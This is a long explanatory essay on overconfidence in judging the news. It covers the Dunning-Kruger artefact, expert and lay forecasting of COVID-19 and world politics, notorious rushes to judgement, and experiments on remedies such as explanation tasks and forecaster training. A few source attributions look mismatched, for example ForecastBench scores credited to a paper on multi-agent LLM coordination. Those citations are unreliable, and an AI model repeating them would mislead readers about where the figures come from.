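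McIntosh and colleagues used the same approach in January 2022 with 537 British adults. Participants judged 30 statements true or false, some about viruses and vaccines and a few about probability, and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" (1) to "very confident" (4). The researchers averaged each person's confidence separately for right and wrong answers, then took the midpoint of the two averages. An ordinary average would tend to be higher for people who got more right, because people are usually surer of right answers.

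Less knowledgeable people were less confident. The correlation between score and confidence was 0.26, and predicted confidence rose from 2.0 for the lowest scorer, who got 28% right, to 2.7 for the highest, who got 97%. People were about equally unsure of their wrong answers whatever their score. High scorers were much surer of their right answers, but low scorers' confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

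The low scorers had poor metacognitive sensitivity, which fits David Dunning's theory that people who lack knowledge can't recognise their mistakes, but perfectly self-aware people would produce the same pattern. For example, two people might always rate their confidence 4 when they know an answer and 1 when they are guessing, and guess right half the time.

| Share of answers known | Score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Midpoint |
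| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 55% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The first person barely distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones, because most of her right answers are lucky guesses and she knows it. Her sensitivity is poor because she knows little, even though she is aware of how little she knows. The midpoint also rises with knowledge, although both people judge their own knowledge perfectly. The results for the British sample therefore fit people who can mostly tell when they are guessing, though they don't rule out that the least knowledgeable are partly unaware of how little they know.

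The survey tested a popular explanation of vaccine hesitancy, that people reject vaccines because they know little but think they know a lot. More sceptical people did know less, but they were also slightly less confident about the quiz (a correlation of −0.12), the opposite of what the explanation predicts. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that distrust may be a better explanation, but they did not measure trust.

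They also criticise earlier work for measuring the same thing twice. A 2018 study by Matthew Motta and colleagues reported that opponents of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella knew least about autism. One of its knowledge questions asked whether the vaccine causes autism. Anyone who believes it does will get the question wrong and oppose the vaccine, so some association between low scores and opposition was guaranteed.

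### What can still be said for Dunning

The artefact explains the shape of the graph, but it doesn't remove the errors. A hospital visitor who scores 35% and believes she knows 70% of what there is to know greatly overestimates her knowledge, even if a better-informed visitor is just as bad at judging his. In practice, the first visitor may be the greater worry. This reply defends the claim that the worst performers overestimate themselves most, but it somewhat weakens the more interesting claim about why they do. It also assumes that visitors who rated their knowledge "seven out of ten" meant they would score 70% on that particular quiz, which few can have intended.

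Dunning can also object that people who know less may be too confident even if they are less confident than better-informed people. McIntosh's four-point scale can't be compared with accuracy, because "a little confident" is not a percentage. But a person who gets half of a set of true-or-false questions right has shown no knowledge, and ought to be "not at all confident". The trend in the British survey implies that such a person would average about 2.2, slightly above "a little confident".

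Some statistical methods avoid the artefact by looking for curves in the data that subtraction could not produce. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that a few such analyses have found real misjudgment among the poorest performers, but they describe it as negligible in practice and limited to a small number of extreme cases.

Measured overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. People can usually tell when they have never heard of the human papillomavirus or a logistic curve. Dunning's account applies best to questions where people know just enough to find a wrong answer plausible, as with the Earth and the Sun. On such questions, ignorant people might well be highly confident. However, a quiz made up entirely of such questions would make almost anyone look overconfident, and it is hard to say how many questions in the news are like this.

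The British sample also included only 21 people (4%) who leaned towards scepticism overall, and 93% of the sample had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The confidence ratings did not cover the disputed claims, and a person who admits to being unsure where the word "vaccine" comes from can still be certain that the vaccines are dangerous.

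## Forecasts and news events that could later be checked

Many opinions about the news are forecasts, which anyone can check later. Researchers have scored such forecasts about a pandemic and about world politics, and found that expertise helped specialists more in one area than in the other.

### Predicting the pandemic

In early April 2020, after COVID-19 had filled the news for weeks, Recchia, Freeman and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public to make four predictions about the pandemic (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist. For each question, people gave their best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

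The table shows how often each group's ranges contained it. The "numerate public" are the quarter of the public who did best on a test of handling numbers.

| Prediction for the end of 2020 | True figure | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
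| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Among people who answered every question, the experts' ranges contained the correct answer for an average of 1.8 of the four questions, compared with 0.7 for the numerate public and 0.5 for the public as a whole. The ranges were meant to contain the correct answer 75% of the time, so the experts were overconfident by about 29 percentage points and the public by about 63. More than half of the public missed all four.

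Both groups expected too few deaths. The experts' median prediction was 30,000 and the public's was 20,000. Their predictions for infections differed far more, with a median of 4 million for the experts and 250,000 for the public. The public also greatly overestimated how deadly the disease was, putting it at 40 deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK.

One possible reason is that people relied on the daily figures in the news. Britain had about 55,000 confirmed cases and 6,000 deaths at the time, but most infected people had not been tested. Someone who mistook confirmed cases for infections would have thought the virus rarer and more lethal than it was, even if she remembered the figures correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known of early estimates of the fatality rate.

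The four questions overlap, so a person who missed all of them may have made only one or two mistakes. The "true" figures for infections and fatality rates are estimates, all from one research team. People also gave their best estimate before their range, which tends to make the range too narrow. But these problems affected both experts and the public, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them. A bigger limitation for the question of instant expertise is that the survey can't show that following the story made people overconfident, because nearly everyone in Britain had been following it and there was no group who hadn't to compare them with.

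Many experts also underestimated the spread of COVID-19 in March 2020. Recchia and colleagues describe an American survey from the middle of that month in which 18 specialists in modelling infectious disease predicted how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March. The actual number, 139,061, was above the range that 15 of them had considered plausible. That same month, members of the public in Germany predicted the year's death toll, and deaths passed their median estimate 16 days later. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British health workers and the public both underestimated the outbreak in March, though the health workers did so somewhat less.

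### Specialists and dilettantes

Expertise helped less in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on world affairs for a living, and published the results in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the total as about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided the probability among them.

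When Daniel Kahneman heard of Tetlock's project in 1988, he joked that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. He turned out to be roughly right. Experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, where Tetlock called them "dilettantes". A specialist on China could predict Canadian politics about as well as a specialist on Canada could, presumably from reading the papers. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, subject expertise raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

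A well-read outsider can judge a foreign crisis about as well as many television specialists, but Tetlock's dilettantes were not ordinary newspaper readers. They typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience in another field, and they had followed public affairs for years. CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarises the book, notes that they were still sophisticated professionals.

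The forecasters in Tetlock's research who were most like instant experts were psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who read a short briefing on each country before making their forecasts. They did much worse than the experts, and even worse than what Tetlock called a chimpanzee, an imaginary forecaster who gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

It may seem odd that people could do worse than random guessing after reading something relevant. Overconfidence is enough to cause it. Imagine a student who always gives 80% to her favourite outcome and 10% to each of the others. Averaging the squared errors over the three outcomes gives

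favourite happens: (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.02

something else happens: (0.8² + 0.9² + 0.1²) / 3 ≈ 0.49

chimpanzee, every time: ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 ≈ 0.22

If her favourite comes true half the time, she is doing far better than chance, which would be right a third of the time. But her score averages 0.25, which is worse than the chimpanzee's, and she would need to be right about 57% of the time to match it. The students' poor result therefore doesn't show that the briefing taught them nothing or that it made them overconfident. To show that it made them overconfident, Tetlock would have needed to compare them with students who forecast without a briefing.

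The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock's book makes the chimpanzee, its stand-in for random guessing, look too good. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out questions experts would consider too easy, which are the ones where specialists agree and are usually right. In a 2007 Econlib post, he added that Tetlock had offered only sensible outcomes, which ruled out absurd random guesses, and had given too little prominence to the students' failure. These objections are reasonable. An outsider who matches a specialist on the hardest questions may still do worse on the rest, and a newcomer to Kazakhstan doesn't know which questions are easy. Tetlock also dislikes the popular reading of the book. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he calls it "a somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite the book as grounds for ignoring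 experts on Brexit.

Style of thinking mattered more than subject knowledge. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's names for two types, "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. Foxes were more accurate, and when events surprised them, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts got worse when they knew more because, as Tetlock explains in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, they used their knowledge selectively to justify extreme predictions. The experts whom the media interviewed most also tended to be the most overconfident, so someone who picks up an opinion of a crisis from the evening news may well be getting it from a hedgehog.

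Tetlock's forecasters also overestimated the probability of change, as did the reader in the Kazakhstan example, who was sure that the government would fall within the month. News coverage might encourage this error, since a government that survives another month rarely makes headlines, but Tetlock's specialists were even more prone to it than the dilettantes.

### The public and practised forecasters

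Forecasting takes skills besides subject knowledge, and some people practise them. From 2011, American intelligence agencies sponsored a forecasting tournament on questions such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2% into groups of "superforecasters". They kept their lead the following year, so their success was not just luck. The project's forecasters as a whole showed very little overconfidence, about as little as weather forecasters.

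The most recent direct comparison with the general public comes from *ForecastBench* (2024), a set of forecasting questions researchers designed to test AI systems. In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from the set, and the researchers took each group's median forecast for each question. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the resulting Brier scores as 0.121 for the public and 0.096 for the superforecasters. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25.

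The public did better here than the essays about instant experts suggest, but these scores are for median forecasts, which hide individual overconfidence. If one person says 95% and another says 15%, their errors partly cancel. The average forecast of Tetlock's hedgehogs was more accurate than 95% of the individual hedgehogs. A typical member of the public therefore probably scored much worse than 0.121. The superforecasters could also read one another's forecasts and reasoning before settling on their own, so practice may not explain all of their lead.

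Nor do the two totals reveal whether the public was overconfident. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts:

B = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here n_k is the number of claims that a person rates at probability p_k, o_k is the share of those that come true, and o is the share of all n claims that come true. The first part measures miscalibration, the second rewards separating likely claims from unlikely ones, and the third depends only on the questions. Dina, who was certain of two false claims, scores 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.40. Carla, who was certain of two true ones, scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

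The third part is the same for everyone who answers identical questions, so the superforecasters' advantage of 0.025 must come from better calibration, better separation or both. Only better calibration would mean that the public was more overconfident.

Practised amateurs can also do well on technical subjects. Recchia and colleagues cite forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, who beat specialists in infectious disease on several questions about COVID-19. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two studies of COVID-19 forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and the other in the United Kingdom. In these studies, people's combined forecasts tended to beat mathematical models for cases, but the models' combined forecasts were better for deaths. Counting only the self-declared experts did not change this pattern.

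Such people differ from instant experts mainly in that, after forming an opinion, they write down a probability, revise it and find out how they scored. Even they often revise too little. Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters in the tournament made bigger errors by underreacting to news than by overreacting.

### Four rushes to judgement

Most people who form opinions about the news never enter a forecasting tournament, and commentators usually illustrate instant expertise with notorious cases, which can be dated fairly precisely.

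On 18 January 2019, pupils from Covington Catholic High School in Kentucky, some of them in "Make America Great Again" hats, came face to face with Nathan Phillips, a Native American activist, at the Lincoln Memorial in Washington. A short video of a boy smiling at Phillips, who was beating a drum, spread that evening. By the next day commentators were denouncing the boys for mobbing an old man, and their school and diocese had condemned them. Longer recordings that circulated on 20 January showed that Phillips had walked up to the pupils, and that another group had been shouting insults at them. In February, investigators hired by the diocese reported no evidence that the boys had made racist remarks to Phillips. The recordings settled who had approached whom, but people who watched all of the footage still disagreed about whether the boys had behaved respectfully.

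In January 2019 the actor Jussie Smollett told Chicago police that two men had attacked him, shouted racist and homophobic abuse and put a rope around his neck. News outlets reported it on 29 January, and the senators Kamala Harris and Cory Booker called it an attempted modern-day lynching the same day. On 20 February prosecutors charged Smollett with making a false report, and a jury convicted him in December 2021. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the conviction in November 2024 because prosecutors had earlier agreed to drop the case. The court did not find that his account was true. Smollett has always denied staging the attack. People who believed him on the first day had some reason to, since most people who report an assault have presumably suffered one. Someone who gave his story a 90% chance of being true might still have been well calibrated, since about one in ten stories given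 that chance should turn out to be false.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced many amateur epidemiologists. On 16 March 2020, when the United States had recorded 67 deaths, the law professor Richard Epstein published an essay projecting about 500 in all. US deaths passed that number a week later. Epstein raised his projection to 5,000, which deaths passed in early April. The official toll for 2020 was 379,705. But Tomas Pueyo, a technology executive with no more training in epidemiology than Epstein, had published an essay on 10 March arguing that true infections far outnumbered confirmed cases and that governments had days to act. Tens of millions of people read it, and its claim about infections held up.

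On the night of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The army did not immediately name one of the helicopter's pilots. By 31 January, users of the social network X were announcing that the unnamed pilot was Jo Ellis, a transgender pilot in the Virginia National Guard, and some claimed that the crash had been deliberate. Ellis, who had not been on board, posted a video that day to prove that she was alive. On 1 February the army named the pilot as Captain Rebecca Lobach.

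Corrections took two days for the Covington video, a week for Epstein's forecast and about a day for the rumour about Ellis. In the Smollett case, the first charges against him came after about three weeks. In at least three of these cases, anyone who had waited until the weekend, or for one more official statement, would have avoided the worst of the error.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

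It is tempting to conclude from such cases that quick opinions are usually wrong, but people remember them because the early judgement failed. Take 100 news stories in which most early commentators reached a firm view, and let them be right about 80. If people remember half of the failures and only one in 50 of the successes, they will remember

20 × 0.5 = 10 failures

80 × 0.02 = 1.6 successes

About 86% of the remembered cases will be failures, although the commentators were wrong only 20% of the time. Selective memory also affects individual reputations, and can work in a person's favour. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that people remember Winston Churchill for recognising early what Nazi Germany was, and forget how wrong he was about India. Tetlock added that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of the most famous correct predictions, but have worse "batting averages" than foxes.

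The record also leaves out people who said nothing. If 1,000 people see a short video, 50 may post furious comments while the other 950 don't care, feel unsure or decide to wait. A journalist who searches for reactions the following week will find comments only from those 50, so it will seem that everyone was certain.

These cases do show that a partial report can be followed by a confident reaction and then a correction, as the popular account describes. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to choose stories on the day they broke, before anyone knew how they would end, and question a random sample of people, including those with nothing to say.

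### Retracted reports from the Iraq war

*Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey about the 2003 invasion of Iraq among people who had not made their opinions public. The researchers gave questionnaires to 872 people at universities in the United States, Australia and Germany between mid-April and early May 2003, while the war was still in the news. The questionnaires described four events that had happened, four that the researchers had invented and four that news outlets had reported as fact before officials retracted or corrected them. On 27 March, for example, Tony Blair said that Iraqi forces had executed captured allied soldiers, and British defence officials substantially qualified the claim the next day.

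People rated how well they remembered each event and how likely it was to be true, from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true). Later in the questionnaire, they said whether they thought the report had been retracted. Among people who remembered the retracted reports and knew about the retractions, the 50 Germans leaned towards thinking the reports false. The 29 Australians gave similar ratings, though there were too few of them to rule out chance. The 62 Americans still thought the reports were true.

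People also answered whether weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. None had, but the media had reported many possible finds, each followed by a denial. About 34% of the Americans wrongly thought that weapons had been found, compared with 17% of the Australians and 5% of the Germans.

Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the differences to suspicion. In all three countries, people who doubted that the war's purpose was to destroy weapons paid more attention to retractions. Many of the Americans also supported a war their country was fighting. Gehlbach's readers changed their minds more readily, but they were reading about an imaginary school in which they had no stake.

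However, the researchers questioned people only after the retractions, so they could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. Suspicious Germans may never have believed the reports, in which case they had no belief to correct. Someone can also know that officials have withdrawn a claim and reasonably think the officials are wrong, especially in wartime. The ratings also don't show how overconfident anyone was, because they are not probabilities.

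## Experiments on reducing overconfidence

Corrections often reach people after they have made up their minds, so researchers have looked for ways to prevent overconfidence. They have asked people to explain a subject, argue for their opinions or list what they don't know, and have trained them to estimate probabilities more accurately.

Lowering confidence helps only where it is too high. The reader in the earlier example was 85% confident about both past and future events in Kazakhstan, but was right about 90% of the past ones and 55% of the future ones. One remedy might lower her confidence to 70% on everything, while another might lower it to 55% for future events and leave it at 85% for past ones. The table assumes that she judges equal numbers of past and future events.

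| Remedy | Confidence, past events | Confidence, future events | Calibration gap | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 85% | 12.5 points | 0.215 |
| Lowers confidence everywhere | 70% | 70% | −2.5 points | 0.200 |
| Lowers confidence about the future only | 85% | 55% | −2.5 points | 0.170 |

Both remedies change her average gap by the same amount, but the second gives her a much better Brier score because she stays confident about the facts she knows. A good remedy should therefore lower confidence where accuracy is low and leave it alone elsewhere. Few experiments have checked whether remedies do this.

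### Explaining how a zip works

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding would look like on a seven-point scale. They rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than they had at first.

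People's ratings of their own knowledge fell more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the fall was not simply a reaction to any hard task. This is some evidence that explaining lowers perceived knowledge mainly where it is too high. But the fall is also the main evidence that the first ratings were too high, so it isn't independent evidence that people corrected themselves in the right places.

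People may also have misunderstood the first question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. On this view, a person who rates her understanding of zips at six out of seven may be rating her ability to use one. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it.

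People may also mistake knowledge they could easily look up for their own, as Fisher's searchers seem to have done. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions search engines and AI systems as sources of this error.

### Explaining a policy

In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman asked people to explain in detail how particular policies would work. One was a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. After explaining a policy, people rated their understanding of it lower, and their opinions of it became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have these effects.

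The finding attracted attention because it offered a simple way to reduce political extremism, but later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the change in opinions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered attempts, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again felt they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their opinions did not become significantly more moderate. In *Puncturing the knowledge illusion does not reduce policy and political extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) found instead that people who set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions.

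Some research on economic opinions also points to a small effect at best. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) measured how far people's opinions were from "uncertain", on a scale from 0 to 2. In one study, 198 people explained how trade with China affects the American economy, and their average distance fell from 0.93 to 0.88, which could have been chance. In the next study, it fell from 0.92 to 0.87, which was statistically significant, but the fall was about as large among people who had explained how recycling works. In the last study, the average did not change.

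Trying to explain a policy therefore seems to lower people's estimates of their own knowledge fairly reliably, but it probably has little effect on how strongly they support or oppose the policy. A woman who finds she can't explain how sanctions work may still support them because she trusts a specialist who supports them, or because she thinks Europe should not trade with a government that shoots protesters.

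### Justifying an opinion

People also overrate how well they can argue for what they believe. Fisher and Keil (2014), in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, asked Americans to rate how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics, from 1 (very poorly) to 7 (very well). The participants then wrote their best arguments on four topics, such as capital punishment, universal health care or the existence of God, and rated themselves again. Among the 95 people in the main analysis, the average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

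Fisher and Keil had other people from the same online pool rate 36 of the arguments, because a fall in self-ratings doesn't show which rating was closer to the truth. These judges used the same scale and had practised on the same examples, so the comparison was fairer than subtracting a test score from a self-rating. The judges' ratings averaged 3.31, while the writers' ratings of their own arguments, made after writing them, averaged 4.03. Writing an argument had evidently not fully corrected people's opinion of their own ability.

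Writing also did little to correct the people who overrated themselves most. Those who cared more about the topics gave themselves higher ratings, both before writing (a correlation of 0.45) and afterwards (0.38), but the judges did not rate their arguments significantly better. If writing had lowered ratings mainly where they were too high, the second correlation should have been much weaker than the first.

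Arguing for the other side first had a more selective effect. In a further study, 53 people wrote arguments against their own positions before rating how well they could defend them. The average rating was about the same as before, at 4.20, but the correlation between ratings and how much people cared dropped to 0.16. Considering the opposing case seems to have removed the most committed people's extra confidence without making everyone less confident, which is close to what a good remedy should do. However, Fisher and Keil compared separate studies rather than randomly assigned groups within one study, and they used a one-sided test. People also still lowered their ratings after writing, to an average of 3.47.

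Fisher and Keil suggest that a difference in topics explains the apparent conflict between their result and the policy experiments, in which listing reasons did not lower perceived understanding. People can discover that they don't know the mechanism of a cap-and-trade system, but an opinion on abortion has no comparable mechanism behind it. Explaining how a policy works and giving reasons for an opinion also overlap in practice. When Meyers and colleagues asked some people how an economic policy works and others why they held their opinion of it, one coder classified 48% of the first group's answers and 43% of the second group's as explanations of how the policy works.

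### Listening to economists

Columnists complain that instant experts ignore real ones, so a remedy that made people listen to specialists might be worthwhile even if it didn't change their confidence. Meyers and colleagues tested whether exposing people's ignorance has this effect. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off" from 1 to 5. They then saw how 100 people had supposedly answered, and rated their agreement again. The researchers told some participants that the 100 people were economists and others that they were members of the public, but showed both groups the same answers.

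In the first study, 204 people rated two statements without writing anything beforehand. In the next three, everyone first wrote some kind of explanation. Only the fifth study randomly assigned people either to explain an economic issue or to copy out a passage of text, a task that shouldn't expose their ignorance. The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the opinion participants saw.

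| Study and writing task | Shift towards economists | Shift towards public | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, none (trade with China) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1, none (gold standard) | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2, how trade with China works | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3, how trade with China works | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 3, how recycling works | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 4, how the issue works | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
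| 4, why they hold their opinion | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4, how a helicopter flies | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 5, how the issue works | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 5, copying a text | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Meyers and colleagues conclude that people don't normally give economists more weight than the public, but do once they notice their own ignorance. In the second, third and fourth studies, people moved significantly further towards the economists. The fifth study should have been decisive, but it found no significant difference between people who explained an issue and people who copied a text.

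The researchers then combined all 2,862 participants and found that those who had written explanations favoured economists significantly more than those who had not. But the comparison group included everyone from the first study, and participants were not randomly assigned to studies. The studies also used different statements and recruited people at different times, so the fifth study remains the better evidence.

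The differences in the table are also smaller than the conclusion suggests. People who had explained nothing still moved further towards the economists each time, by 0.06, 0.18 and 0.12 points. These differences were not statistically significant, but they may be real and too small for the samples to detect. If so, people already listened to economists slightly more, and writing an explanation added perhaps 0.05 to 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

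Even if the effect is real, it may not be limited to the topic people try to explain. People who tried to explain how a helicopter flies showed about the same preference for economists as people who tried to explain an economic issue. Meyers and colleagues infer that failing to explain one thing makes people feel ignorant in general. That might help someone who knows nothing about trade, but it could also make them doubt subjects they understand well. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't ask for probabilities.

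### Listing what is missing

In Kahneman's account, people become too confident because they don't think of the information they lack. An obvious remedy is to make them think of it. In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues asked people to write down two missing facts that would help them answer each question. For instance, a person asked which car has the largest engine might write that she doesn't know what a Mazda CX-5 is.

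In one experiment, 254 students answered eight general knowledge questions with four options each. Those who did no extra task were 61.1% confident and 37.6% correct. Those who listed unknowns were 56.8% confident and 41.3% correct, so their calibration gap was 8 points smaller:

61.1 − 37.6 = 23.5 points

56.8 − 41.3 = 15.5 points

About half of the improvement came from lower confidence and half from higher accuracy, but the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. Listing unknowns gives people no new information about the answer, so there is little reason to expect it to make them more accurate.

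The researchers compared this with an older remedy from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, asking people why a different answer might be right. Students who did this were as confident as those who did nothing, but 44.2% of their answers were correct. Presumably some of them switched after noticing a better option. Reading the other side's case had a similarly modest effect on participants' confidence in Gehlbach's study.

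A second experiment tested whether the remedy lowers confidence where it should. Walters and colleagues had 250 people answer ten randomly selected two-option questions, then ten more while either listing unknowns or giving reasons for the other answer. Among those who listed unknowns, confidence fell from 67.8% to 62.8% while accuracy stayed at about 62%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 5.5 points to 0.8. Giving reasons for the other answer reduced the gap only from 4.5 points to 3.4, though the difference between the two remedies was not statistically significant.

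People were overconfident about some subjects, such as calories, atomic weights and which president was elected first. They were well calibrated or underconfident about others, including state populations and how much films had earned. The researchers split the sample when classifying the subjects, to avoid mistaking chance for overconfidence. Listing unknowns cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.3 points to 6.8 on the subjects where people were overconfident. On the other subjects, the gap went from −2.6 to −3.9, a change that could easily be due to chance.

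A good remedy should produce this pattern, and this is the most direct evidence so far for any of the remedies, but it is not conclusive. The effect was 7.2 points larger on the first kind of subject, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 14.8 (p = 0.063), so the remedy may have lowered confidence equally on both kinds.

Listing unknowns also requires some knowledge, as Walters and colleagues acknowledge. An intelligence analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons might forget to consider whether it has enriched uranium, but would think of it if asked what was missing. That question wouldn't help someone who doesn't know that such weapons need enriched uranium. The remedy might therefore work worst for people new to a subject, such as the reader who never thought of the army's loyalty in Kazakhstan. A journalist could supply the list instead, but Walters and colleagues did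 not test lists written by someone else.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The remedies described so far take a few minutes, and their effects were measured almost immediately, whereas training is meant to last. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes two earlier attempts at training. One gave people 45 minutes of instruction and 22 hour-long test sessions, and the other gave them six two-hour sessions. People became better calibrated, but the benefit faded with time and carried over only partly to other tasks.

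The forecasting tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered made a much larger test possible. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The training took about an hour and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence, then gave them a quiz in which they rated their confidence, and told them how accurate they had been.

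| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among forecasters who worked alone, but they were only about 4 points overconfident without it, compared with an average of 9 points in earlier research that Moore and colleagues cite. The trained group's confidence was 1.4 points lower and its accuracy 0.8 points higher. The same change would hardly help a news reader who was 30 points overconfident. Training might well do more for someone with more overconfidence to correct, but the tournament didn't include many such people.

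Training did not stop people from claiming complete certainty either. Forecasters said they were 100% sure in 7.8% of their forecasts, and these came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made with 95% confidence. Accuracy dropped near 100% confidence in every group, trained or not. The worst of these very confident forecasts came soon after a question opened, when forecasters had seen the least news about it, which is roughly what columnists would expect.

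As more news arrived, however, forecasters became both more confident and more accurate, whereas Oskamp's readers had become only more confident. The forecasters had an advantage because the news made the outcomes easier to predict.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through four tournament years and scored accuracy on Brier's original, doubled scale, where lower scores are better. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained forecasters averaged 0.38. Over the four years, trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 12% better.

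The advantage lasted throughout each tournament year, about nine months. It also carried over to new topics, since the training taught general methods and each year brought new questions, on subjects as different as a Syrian no-fly zone and Russian missile tests. These results are much better than the earlier laboratory ones, possibly because forecasters kept practising and regularly saw their scores. But everyone in the tournament received scores, so we can't tell whether the advantage would have lasted without them. Feedback alone can't have been enough, because calibration did not improve with each extra year of forecasting.

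The size of the benefit for newcomers is less certain. Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and the training may have affected who continued that long. Returning forecasters stayed in the same condition, so some had taken the course more than once. Among new forecasters, training improved scores by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The third-year result could have been chance, and the other two fell just short of statistical significance.

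Forecasters had especially good scores when they said they had used what the course called comparison classes, which meant considering how often similar events occur. Someone who has just started following Kazakhstan could do this by asking how often governments facing mass protests fall within a month. But forecasters chose which method to report for each forecast, and comparison classes may be easiest to find for questions that are already easy to forecast.

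Training also seems to have made forecasters better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, not just less confident. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that it improved both calibration and *resolution*, the part of Murphy's formula that measures this skill. Subtracting ten points from every forecast might improve calibration, but it would leave resolution unchanged, because the same forecasts would still be grouped together.

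Mellers and colleagues also scored forecasts made in the first week after a question opened, when opinions were most like a newcomer's. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% on every question with two outcomes would score 0.50. In the first year, people who worked alone without training scored 0.44 in that week, and those with probability training scored 0.40. Training therefore helped a little, but early forecasts remained hard.

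These forecasters were unlike most people who form quick opinions about the news. In Moore and colleagues' sample, 26% had a doctorate and 83% were men, and most spent several hours a week researching their forecasts. They also knew that someone would score their forecasts.

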